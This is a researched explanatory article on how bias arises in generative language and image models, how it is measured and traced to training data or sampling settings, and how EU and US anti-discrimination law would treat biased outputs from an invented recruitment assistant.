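# Bias and discrimination in generative AI: how they arise, how they are measured, and who decides what remaining risk is acceptable

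## What bias, discrimination and residual risk mean

Generative AI models are computer models that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. They learn from very large collections of human writing and pictures, and pick up patterns in how people describe and depict one another. As a result, they often treat or depict people differently according to sex, ethnic origin, age, disability and similar traits. Many of these differences are harmless, but others demean people or deprive them of opportunities, and anti-discrimination law forbids some of them. Developers can reduce the differences, but no known method removes them all, and neither the law nor the draft European standards for AI specify how much may remain.

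### How the models produce text and images

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, several hundred times for an answer of a few paragraphs. Because of this randomness, the same request can produce different answers. Whether a model is biased therefore depends on how likely it is to give each answer, which a single output seldom settles. If a model completing a sentence about a nurse gives "she" a far higher probability than "he", most of the nurses it writes about will be women, though any one of them could be a man.

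The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple, connected computing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units, called "weights", to improve its performance. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, an engineer who wants to stop a model from favouring men for engineering jobs has no line of code to find and delete.

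Many image generators use diffusion. The developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the network to estimate that noise, so that subtracting it recovers the picture. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, while the user's text steers the result towards pictures with similar captions. Other generators assemble an image piece by piece, much as a language model assembles a sentence. With either method, the user's request leaves most of the picture unspecified. Someone who types "a site manager at work" has not specified the manager's sex, age or skin colour, but the image has to show something, so the model fills in these details with whatever its training made likely.

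Developers train these models in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as example answers written by people. In a common variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. Both stages change the model's weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction in ordinary language that the maker of an application places before whatever the user types. It might tell the model to act as a recruiting assistant and to consider only skills and experience. A system prompt is easy to write or change, but it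 is only another input and doesn't change the weights, so the tendencies from training remain.

The model is also only one part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such systems often include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. These additions can hide a model's bias or add to it, so testing the model alone may give different results from testing the finished product.

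### A recruitment assistant and the people around it

In an invented example, a software company sells a recruitment assistant to employers. The company pays a large AI developer for access to a general-purpose model that handles text and images, rather than training one from scratch, and has added a system prompt, some fine-tuning and an interface for recruiters. A recruiter uploads the CVs for a vacancy, and the assistant ranks them with a short comment on each. It also writes the job advert and illustrates it with a picture of people at work. One of the company's customers is a logistics firm that receives far more applications than its staff can read.

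The EU's AI Act calls these parties providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal activity. The software company is therefore the provider of the recruitment assistant, and the logistics firm is its deployer. The large AI developer is the provider of the underlying model. Because the software company integrates that model into a system, the Act also calls it a "downstream provider". Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the definitions of provider and deployer, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

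The applicants did not sign any of the contracts between these companies, and most of them will never learn where they ranked or why. The assistant also affects some people the employer never sees, because they conclude from the advert's wording or picture that the firm wants somebody else and never send a CV.

### Bias, unfairness and discrimination

Danks and London complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that public debate had grouped so many distinct issues under "algorithmic bias" that the term had little coherent meaning left. One reason is that engineers and the public use the word differently. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards organisations, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. CEN/CLC adopted the text in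 Europe under the same title in 2023. Bias in this sense is not necessarily a fault, because any system that sorts things has to treat some of them differently from others. The recruitment assistant is biased in this sense when it puts holders of a forklift licence at the top of the list for a forklift job, as the logistics firm wants it to.

Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly, to mean an error that consistently pushes results in one direction, whereas random errors cancel out over many cases. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, found that this view does not capture the full range of risks. For example, a model that perfectly predicted a firm's past hiring decisions would have no statistical bias when measured against them, but it would repeat every prejudice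 in them.

Whether a bias is objectionable is a matter of judgement. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a handbook for Europe's equality bodies (the public institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination), calls a bias "normative" once people find the preference behind it problematic for social, ethical or legal reasons. That judgement can depend on the setting. ISO/IEC give the example of age, which can be an unacceptable basis for choosing between job applicants but a vital one for choosing between medical treatments. They also count some deliberate bias as beneficial, such as favouring one sex in hiring to make up for its past underrepresentation in an occupation, though this does not settle whether the law allows it.

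Standards writers usually speak of "unwanted" bias. Mittelstadt points out that this means bias outside what the provider or deployer meant the system to do. The word is therefore an unreliable guide to what is objectionable. In an ISO/IEC example, a CV-ranking program that rewards years of continuous service disadvantages people returning to work after caring for relatives. A logistics manager may sincerely want staff with unbroken careers, in which case the bias would not count as "unwanted", but it would still disadvantage the carers.

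ISO/IEC also distinguish fairness from bias. Bias concerns how a system treats people, while fairness concerns the effects on them, so bias and unfairness can each occur without the other. A university that hires disproportionately many people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them, but few people would call this unfair as long as its definition of a relevant qualification does not itself discriminate. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased, but qualified candidates could reasonably consider it unfair. The document does not formally define fairness, on the grounds that views of it vary too much between cultures, generations and political outlooks.

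Discrimination is a legal term for a difference in treatment or effect that anti-discrimination law forbids. The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. If the assistant marked a CV down because it had a woman's name, that would suggest direct discrimination. If it marked down every CV with a career break, and most of those breaks belonged to women, a finding of indirect discrimination would depend on whether the employer could justify the practice, under legal tests that vary between jurisdictions.

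Objectionable bias and unlawful discrimination only partly overlap. A chatbot's joke about old people and computers may offend many users without giving any of them a legal claim, and a rule that everyone in an office considered harmless can turn out to be indirect discrimination. The AI Act does little to clarify the boundary. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, but Mittelstadt found that it defines neither bias nor discrimination risk.

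### Kinds of harm

The usual vocabulary for the damage comes from a review of computing research by Shelby and colleagues, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022). It has five categories, of which three matter most for a system like the recruitment assistant. (The other two are harm to relations between people, such as stalking or harassment with the help of technology, and harm to society at large.)

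Allocative harm is the unfair loss of an opportunity or resource. For example, an applicant suffers allocative harm if she misses out on an interview because an AI assistant ranked her CV too low on the basis of her sex.

Representational harm means demeaning, stereotyping or leaving out a group, whether or not an identifiable person loses anything. Suppose the assistant illustrates every advert for warehouse work with dark-skinned men and every advert for management with white men. No particular person has lost a job because of any one picture, but together the adverts repeat a stereotype to everyone who reads them. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in image generators, also counts a group's complete absence from a system's output as a representational harm.

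Unequal quality of service means that a system works less well for some people than for others. Language models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so the assistant might summarise an English CV accurately but garble one in Estonian. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists several resulting harms, including alienation and the extra work people must do to get the same result as everyone else. For example, an applicant with an Estonian CV may have to write a second one in English.

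The categories overlap. A garbled summary is poor service, but it can also lose a candidate an interview if the recruiter relies on it to draw up a shortlist. There is also no agreed list of categories. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), researchers writing about generative systems often group poor service, stereotyping and denigration under representational harm, and it is frequently unclear which harm a test with a broad label measures. This grouping makes the recruitment assistant harder to assess, because garbled summaries and stereotyped pictures need different tests and fixes.

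Representational harm poses another problem because the offending text or image is separate from the damage it does. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of language to describe this. It treats a system's output as performing an act, such as stereotyping a group, and the harm as the effect of that act in the world. A tester can count such acts in a thousand adverts, but learning their effects requires finding out what the adverts did to the people who read them.

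### Risk and what remains of it

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, but the definition does not specify how to combine the two. For example, it does not determine whether the risk is greater from an assistant that very occasionally shuts a qualified person out of work or from one that regularly produces mildly patronising adverts.

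Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. Suppose that in one year 10,000 women with a career break apply through the assistant to its customers. All of them are good enough for a shortlist, but the assistant wrongly drops 2% because of the break, so 200 women lose an interview. The software company then fine-tunes the model again and reduces the rate to 0.5%, which means 50 women still lose an interview. The loss has become less likely, but it is just as severe for the women it affects.

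Nobody should expect further work to bring the figure to zero and keep it there. Schwartz and colleagues state that zero risk of bias is not achievable in an AI system, and Mittelstadt writes that an unbiased model does not exist. One reason is that reducing one kind of bias can introduce or increase another. If a provider teaches the assistant to overlook career breaks, the assistant may still mark down people with many short contracts, or begin to do so more heavily. ISO/IEC therefore warn against treating correction as something to "set-and-forget". Averages can also mislead. Schwartz and colleagues note that closing the gap between disabled and other applicants as groups will not necessarily stop an assessment from screening out a particular person because of a disability.

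Because correction is incomplete, somebody decides what risk may remain. They can do this openly by setting an acceptability criterion before testing, a rule that states which harm counts, for whom, and at what level the system must not go into use. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* asks anyone who designs a measurement to set a threshold at which the harm becomes serious enough to matter in its context, and to give reasons for it. Technical standards will probably not set that threshold. Mittelstadt expects them to offer methods for measuring a gap between groups but to leave those who build and use the system to decide whether the gap is acceptable. He also sees a loophole in the AI Act, because providers declare the level of accuracy to expect. A provider that declares a low level for some group can sell a system that works as described and still harms that group.

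The companies can also make this decision by default. If the software company releases the assistant without setting a limit, and the logistics firm switches it on without asking for one, both have accepted those 50 lost interviews, probably without knowing the number.

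## Tracing where a model's biases come from

Bias can enter at every stage of a model's production and use. People write texts and take photographs, and developers collect some of these, filter them and pair the photographs with captions. Human raters judge the model's answers, and later a system prompt and the sampling settings shape each output. Different people control these stages. The software company behind the recruitment assistant can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but it cannot change the text on which the large AI developer pretrained the model.

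### What people wrote and photographed

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Suppose that in this text "he" follows the words "the engineer said that" nine times out of ten, and "she" follows them once. Training penalizes each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. A model that gave each pronoun 50% would incur an average penalty of 0.69. At 90% for "he" the average falls to 0.33, and at 99% it rises to 0.47, because each "she" now incurs a much larger penalty. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so training pushes the model towards those frequencies, whether the nine-to-one ratio came from prejudice, the make-up of the profession or writers' habits.

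*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed this process through more than 780 saved versions of language models. The researchers recorded how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, this score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary text. The researchers then counted how often the words in each pair occurred together in the training data. Where the data favoured the stereotyped wording more strongly, the model tended to as well. This correlation was absent before training and statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards. A correlation can't prove the cause, but this is the pattern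 the penalty would produce.

Image data contains similar associations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent sex and ethnicity of people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In images with crime-related words in their captions, people labeled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as in the collection overall, people labeled Black about one and a half times as often, and people labeled White 22% less often.

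The same researchers checked whether such patterns reach the models. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and compared the share of women in the collection's images with the share in images generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The share in the collection explained about 64% of the variation between words in the generated images. This figure measures how well the data predict which words lean male or female, so it does not mean that balancing the data would remove 64% of the bias. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

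### What developers collected and discarded

Web data are a lopsided sample of what people have written and photographed. In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) describe the data as overwhelmingly English-language and Western, and produced by people with the education and access to publish online. In the image collection that Girrbach and colleagues labelled, 42% of the people detected looked male and 35% female, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people outnumbered Black people, the next largest ethnic group, by about four to one.

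Researchers can test what a source contributes by training otherwise identical models with and without it. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their stereotype tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Stereotyping by physical appearance increased whichever source they removed. A model trained on a three-to-one mix of two collections scored as more stereotyped than models trained on either collection alone.

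Developers use quality filters to discard much of the text they collect. A typical filter is a small classifier that scores each document by its resemblance to text the developers consider good, and drops those that score low. A filter that gives high scores to an encyclopaedic style can discard a lot of dialect and informal writing, and with it much of what some groups have written about themselves. When Yahia and colleagues examined models trained on only the top tenth of documents, the overall score on one stereotype test was 3.7 percentage points higher for one web collection and 1.9 points lower for another. Chance may account for some of this. The scores of ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, spanned almost 4 points on the same test, and 19 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. A developer who sees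 a small improvement after changing a filter therefore can't be sure the filter caused it.

### What captions mention

People tend to mention what they find unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions in Stable Diffusion's training data stated the person's sex for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The images whose captions don't state a sex are therefore more heavily male than the images of mechanics overall, which changes what an image generator learns about the word "mechanic" when it appears without a stated sex.

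Suppose that a collection has 100 pictures of mechanics, 25 of them women. At the rates above, 17 of the women have captions that mention their sex, and the other eight have captions that just say "mechanic". About 52 of the 75 men also have these plain captions. Women are therefore a quarter of the mechanics but only 13% of those with plain captions. The prompt "a mechanic at work" doesn't mention sex either, so a generator that has accurately learned which pictures go with which captions will show a woman about 13% of the time.

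### What raters preferred

Human raters usually see one or two answers to a single request. A rater who reads a favourable comment on a CV can't tell whether the same CV under another name would have received a less favourable one. A slight preference that many raters share can therefore affect thousands of judgements, and the model trained on them, without being noticed.

The effect of raters' judgements is hard to isolate because they are only one part of fine-tuning. Most researchers compare the base model with the finished assistant, which tests the tuning as a whole. Yahia and colleagues found modest changes after tuning. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in one model family and 10% in another, and shrank by 9% in a third. They also distorted the network's internal representation of the word for the group, which weakened the stereotype, and then restored the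 lost signals one location at a time. Signals copied from the base model restored the stereotype in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own signals did, so tuning had left the mechanism behind the stereotype largely unchanged. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise reports that tuning generally raised the level of expertise in models' answers but hardly changed how demographic groups ranked.

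Tuning appears to change hiring decisions more than it changes results on sentence tests. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 9 base models and 20 tuned ones on 70,800 choices each between two candidates. The weight on being a woman rose from 0.025 in the base models to 0.136 in the tuned ones, in women's favour. The weight on being Black rose from 0.019 to 0.094, also in the candidate's favour, while the penalty for a disability doubled. But the weight on education also rose more than sixfold. Tuning seems to have made the models respond more strongly to most information about a candidate, including traits they should ignore. This may explain why sentence tests show so little change, since a base model can hold an association that has little effect on its choices until it is tuned to make them.

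*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found small shifts in favour of Black and female candidates after tuning, and a larger one against candidates over 40. A provider that checks only sex and ethnicity could miss the shift against older candidates. The direction of bias can also change between generations of models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), the older GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names, while models from July 2024 onwards either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names. Differences in tuning or pretraining data could explain the change.

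### What the system prompt adds

A system prompt can introduce a preference directly. If the software company told its assistant to look for people who would suit "a young, dynamic team", older applicants could lose out whatever the model had learned before.

The effect can also be accidental. Many newer image generators pass the user's request through a language model, which interprets or expands it following a built-in system prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, found that four such generators produced more skewed images than four without a language model. This is weak evidence about system prompts, since the two groups also differ in other ways, so the researchers then removed only the default system prompts. The internal representation of requests such as "a botanist" became less strongly associated with one sex, and decoding it back into text produced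 far fewer gendered words. The decoded text and the finished images agreed on demographic traits 64% of the time, though some of that agreement would occur by chance.

The same rewriting step can reduce bias if its instructions are written to do so. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had language models rewrite requests and got more varied pictures, although some strayed from what the user had wanted. Abiri and Towfigh recount a notorious case of this, in which an instruction to generate diverse images led Google's Gemini to produce racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

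### How sampling sharpens a skew

When the software picks a word, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours more likely words. The software raises each word's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30% in an advert for a site manager. At temperature 1, these figures don't change. At temperature 0.5, the software squares 0.7 and 0.3 to get 0.49 and 0.09, then divides each by their sum, 0.58, which gives "he" about 84% and "she" about 16%. If the software always picks the most likely word, "he" appears in every advert. A temperature of 2 would lower "he" to about 60%, but it would also even out the probabilities for every other choice of word, making the text more erratic. The model's weights are the same in all these cases. A provider that chooses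 a low temperature to make its adverts more consistent will also get the stereotypical "he" more often.

Image generators have a comparable setting, the guidance scale. At each step the network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's request and once without it. The software takes the difference between the two estimates and multiplies it by the guidance scale, which pushes the picture harder towards the request. In an idealised description that Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give, the chance of a picture is proportional to

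p(picture) × p(request | picture)^w

where w is the guidance scale. The second factor measures how well the request fits the picture, and raising it to a power works much like lowering the temperature. Suppose a generator shows equal numbers of men and women when it has no request, and 70% men for "site manager" at a scale of 1. If all pictures of men fit the request equally well, and likewise all pictures of women, a scale of 2 gives 84% men and a scale of 4 gives 97%.

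Real generators follow this formula only roughly, but the tendency is measurable. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of people in 33 occupations at five guidance scales. With the generator FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by 16 percentage points on average between scales. In another test, on 25 occupations, stronger guidance increased the majority sex's share for 96% of requests about mostly male occupations, but only 40% of requests about mostly female ones. The researchers attribute this imbalance to the estimate made without a request, which leans female in this generator. Guidance subtracts that estimate, so it pushes pictures towards men. The imbalance shrank when they shifted the empty request towards "male", which supports their explanation.

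Other settings also affect bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked one version of Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer and changed only the number of denoising steps. The share of pictures that matched the male stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%.

### Whether image generators amplify bias

Researchers disagree about whether image generators exaggerate the bias in their training data or mostly reproduce it. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification as how much further the generated images were from an even split between the sexes than the training images were. If 25% of training images of engineers show women but only 10% of generated ones do, the distances from an even split are 25 and 40 percentage points, so the amplification is 15 points. They tested Stable Diffusion on 62 occupations, using short prompts such as "a photo of the face of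 an engineer". The result depended heavily on which training images they used for comparison.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All training images whose caption names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those whose caption does not state the person's sex | 8.66 |
| Those whose caption is closest in wording to the request | 6.76 |
| Those with close wording and no mention of sex | 4.35 |
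| Requests copied word for word from the training captions | 0.68 |

Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch between detailed captions and short requests. The last figure slightly understates the model's amplification, because more than half of the captions state the person's sex and the generator nearly always depicts that sex. For copied captions that don't mention sex, amplification was 2.05 points.

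Other researchers still describe image generators as amplifying bias. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reached that conclusion from more than two million usable images, and found that larger models were not noticeably less biased. Some of the disagreement is about what generated images should be compared with. Roos and colleagues point out that comparing them with employment statistics, as some studies do, can't show whether the model or its training data caused the difference. They also found that one trained model could reduce the bias in its data at some sampling settings and amplify it at others, so no single number describes how much the model amplifies bias. Caption mismatch can't explain these changes, because the training data and the request stay the same.

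The evidence favours Seshadri and colleagues' view that the early generator they tested mostly reflected the bias in its data and amplified it only slightly. Guidance can amplify bias further, by an amount that differs between generators. People looking at the logistics firm's adverts see the same pictures whether the bias comes from the data or from guidance. Whoever has to fix the adverts needs to know which, because rewriting captions will not undo the effect of a high guidance scale.

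### Training on other models' output

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, so a skew from sampling can become part of the next model's weights. Suppose the model that gives "he" a 70% probability writes training text at temperature 0.5. That text will have "he" 84% of the time, and a second model trained only on it will learn that rate. If the second model writes text for a third at the same temperature, the figure rises to about 97%. If both models sampled at temperature 1, the figure would stay near 70%. Adding human text slows the rise. If half of the second model's training text were human-written, with "he" 70% of the time, the model would learn about 77%.

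Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, raise the possibility that bias will worsen in this way as AI-generated text takes up more of the training data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gives a hint that habits can pass between models. It examined how easily a cue, such as an answer suggested by the user, sways a model. In four of five model families, the base models changed their answers in only 0.2% to 4% as many cases as the tuned versions. The Qwen base model was the exception. Its developers had used earlier, already tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so it may have picked up the habit from that data. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from one model family, there was no comparable model trained only on human text, and giving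 in to a user's suggestion is not a social bias.

Machine-written data could also reduce bias. Seshadri and colleagues suggest automatically rewriting captions to resemble what users type. In the example of the 100 mechanics, a captioning program that left out everyone's sex would teach the generator that 25% of mechanics are women, instead of 13%. But the program would have to describe men and women the same way in other respects, or it would add a bias of its own.

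### Tracing one output to its training data

An applicant whom the assistant ranked low might want to know which training texts were responsible. The exact test would be to retrain the model without the suspected text and compare the rankings. For a large model this could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and removing a single document would usually change almost nothing, because thousands of others contain the same association. The finished model also contains no record of what each document contributed, because training spreads the effects of all of them over billions of weights.

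Attribution methods try to approximate that test without retraining. One family, influence functions, calculates how small changes to the weights would affect an output, then uses this to estimate how much the output would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. Documents are ranked by these estimates, which rely on simplifications that suit large networks poorly and require access to both the weights and the training data. For models with public training data, simpler search tools can find passages that match an output word for word. A match shows where a model could have picked up a phrase, but these tools can't trace the source of a CV's low ranking, because a ranking has no wording to search for.

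Abiri and Towfigh conclude that nobody can practically trace an output to an identifiable source, which is fair for most single outputs. But they go too far in concluding from this that anti-discrimination law has "no lever to pull" to reduce a model's bias, because researchers can link a model's general tendencies to whole datasets, by counting associations in the data or by training with and without a source. Such experiments can reveal a way to reduce bias, even if it has side effects, as removing Reddit did.

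The software company can't run these experiments because it has neither the pretraining data nor the money. It can still narrow down the source by changing one stage at a time, running the same CVs with and without its system prompt, at several temperatures, and before and after its own fine-tuning. If a gap between men and women persists throughout, it probably came from the general-purpose model, and only that model's developer can trace it further.

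## Which outputs anti-discrimination law covers and who is liable

An applicant who sues over a low ranking does not have to show which stage of the model's development caused it. Under EU law, a practice can be discriminatory even if the employer neither intended nor noticed the discrimination. The outcome depends on whom the practice disadvantaged, in what area of life, and whether the employer can justify it. Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) found hardly any case law on discrimination by AI, let alone generative AI, so their analysis in *Generative Discrimination* mostly extends older rulings to new facts.

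### The tests in EU law

EU directives set minimum rules against discrimination, which each member state writes into its national law. They protect six characteristics: sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Poverty is not one of them. A claimant whose disadvantage is unrelated to any of the six has no case under the directives, however arbitrary or unfair the treatment. For example, job applicants would have no case if the assistant marked down every CV in an unusual typeface.

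The disadvantage must also arise in an area that the directives cover. They protect all six characteristics in employment, including recruitment. For goods and services offered to the public, EU law protects only sex and ethnic origin, and any further protection depends on national law.

In a claim of direct discrimination, the claimant needs a comparator, someone without the claimant's protected characteristic whom the employer treats better in a comparable situation. The comparator can be hypothetical, because the directives also cover how the employer would have treated such a person. A paired test, in which two CVs differ only in the name, provides a nearly ideal comparator. In a claim of indirect discrimination, the comparison is between groups, and the claimant usually needs statistics to show the disadvantage.

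An employer's defences depend on the kind of discrimination. For direct discrimination at work, the main exception is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". Hacker and colleagues explain that this applies only if the employer would rather leave the post vacant than fill it with someone who lacks the trait. The rules on age are looser, because member states may allow age limits that serve a legitimate aim of employment policy. An employer can justify indirect discrimination much more easily, by showing that the rule pursues a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. In an example from Hacker and colleagues, a German law firm could probably justify requiring excellent German from its lawyers, but a company probably could not justify requiring flawless German for a job that doesn't need it.

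The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. Even those first facts are hard to find for an applicant who has received a one-line rejection from a firm that uses the assistant. In the Meister case of 2012, the EU's top court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as evidence of discrimination.

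### The tests in American law

The main US federal statutes against employment discrimination are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; the Americans with Disabilities Act; and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over.

Disparate treatment requires intent. A plaintiff without an open admission of intent usually shows that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a legitimate reason, and she has to persuade the court that the reason is a pretext. This approach works badly against an employer who relied on a model's ranking and did not know that the model marked women down.

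An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. The plaintiff first shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served its purpose. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability, but private plaintiffs can still sue on this basis.

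In the US, the plaintiff has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. In the EU, the employer has to show that its practice is necessary, which is difficult if a less discriminatory one would work. An employer that never compared the assistant with another way of shortlisting candidates would therefore be in a weaker position in the EU than in the US.

### A lower score for one group

Suppose the recruitment assistant gives a CV 82 points under the name Thomas and 74 under the name Julia. The protected characteristic is sex, the area is recruitment, and the comparator is the same CV with a man's name. In the EU this is strong evidence of direct discrimination, and the logistics firm cannot plausibly defend it by arguing that only men can work in its warehouse.

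A penalty for career breaks would instead raise the question of indirect discrimination, and the firm could try to justify it. A model that marks down membership of a women's football club, even after the software company has removed all names, would be harder to classify. Hacker and colleagues class most discrimination by conventional scoring systems as indirect, but they cite other scholars who would call much of it direct. The classification matters because an employer found to have discriminated directly can't argue that the ranking was a proportionate way to handle 3,000 applications.

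Hacker and colleagues also suggest treating the use of the whole AI system as the neutral practice. They compare it to a nightclub's use of bouncers, which is neutral even if some bouncers discriminate. A claimant could then challenge the assistant's overall effect on women without explaining how it scored any one CV. She would still need figures for many applicants, and courts differ on how large the gap must be.

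In the United States, the natural claim over either the name or the career break is disparate impact, because the employer probably did not intend to discriminate.

### An advert that deters women

An advert can discriminate before anyone applies. The leading EU ruling concerns Feryn, a Belgian company that sells and installs doors. According to Eurofound's *Landmark ECJ ruling discriminatory recruitment policies*, its director said the company was looking for fitters but could not employ workers of Moroccan origin because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. The Belgian equality body sued over these statements alone.

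The court ruled that such a declaration is itself direct discrimination in recruitment because it is "clearly likely to strongly dissuade certain candidates" from applying and so hinders their access to work (reproduced in Law and Pluralism's *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v. Firma Feryn NV*). The European Court of Justice's (2008) press release added that there can be direct discrimination without an identifiable complainant. The legal news service Out-Law reports that the statements also shifted the burden of proof, because they were enough to presume a discriminatory recruitment policy, which the employer then had to disprove.

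In 2020 the same court, now called the Court of Justice of the European Union, applied this reasoning to a man who had said in a broadcast that he would never recruit gay people to his firm. It held that national law may let an association claim damages even if there is no identifiable victim.

Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from the two rulings: the statement must have a real link to an employer's recruitment policy, decisively influence hiring (at least in the eyes of the group concerned), and be public. A general chatbot's remark to a user that "gay people should not be hired" will usually not meet these conditions, because it has no connection to any employer's vacancy. The assistant's adverts meet them much more easily. If the logistics firm publishes a text asking for "strong men for the night shift", it has announced its own policy for a real vacancy, even if a language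 model wrote the text. American law also forbids job adverts that state a preference for one sex, unless sex is a genuine qualification for the job.

Subtler wording is harder to challenge. An advert for a "dominant, fiercely competitive" shift leader doesn't mention sex, so a claimant would probably have to argue indirect discrimination and show that the wording kept women from applying. On grammatical gender, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a bank did not discriminate against a female customer by using the masculine form of "customer" in its documents, because people still commonly understood that form to include everyone. That ruling may not protect a job advert, which has to attract people who can look elsewhere.

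### An insult to a user

Suppose a recruiter at the logistics firm mentions in a request that she is Muslim, and the assistant replies with a slur. The assistant has not denied her a job or a service, so the relevant category is harassment, which EU law treats as a form of discrimination. Harassment is unwanted conduct that is related to a protected characteristic, violates a person's dignity, and creates an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment. The slur clearly meets the first three requirements, but a single reply may not be enough to create such an environment.

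The legal standard can be demanding. In 2009, Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected a claim over xenophobic graffiti that an employer had failed to remove from a workplace toilet, partly because it affected only a small area of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues argue that a chatbot is different, because conversation is the service itself and because a model that has produced an insult once will probably produce it again for other users. They want courts to presume that the insult will be repeated unless the provider or deployer proves it was a one-off.

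The presumption is partly reasonable because all users' outputs come from the same probabilities, but an insult can recur without being pervasive. A slur that appears in one out of 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a million, and almost no users will see it. For most rare insults, a claimant would need evidence of what people like her typically experience, such as repeated tests of similar requests.

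Protection also depends on the area of life. The law protects the recruiter because she is at work. If a shop's chatbot insulted a gay customer, the EU directives would not protect him, because their rules on goods and services don't cover sexual orientation. He would depend on national law, such as Germany's, which goes further. Hacker and colleagues' harassment argument relies heavily on treating a public chatbot as a service, so it is strongest for sex and ethnic origin.

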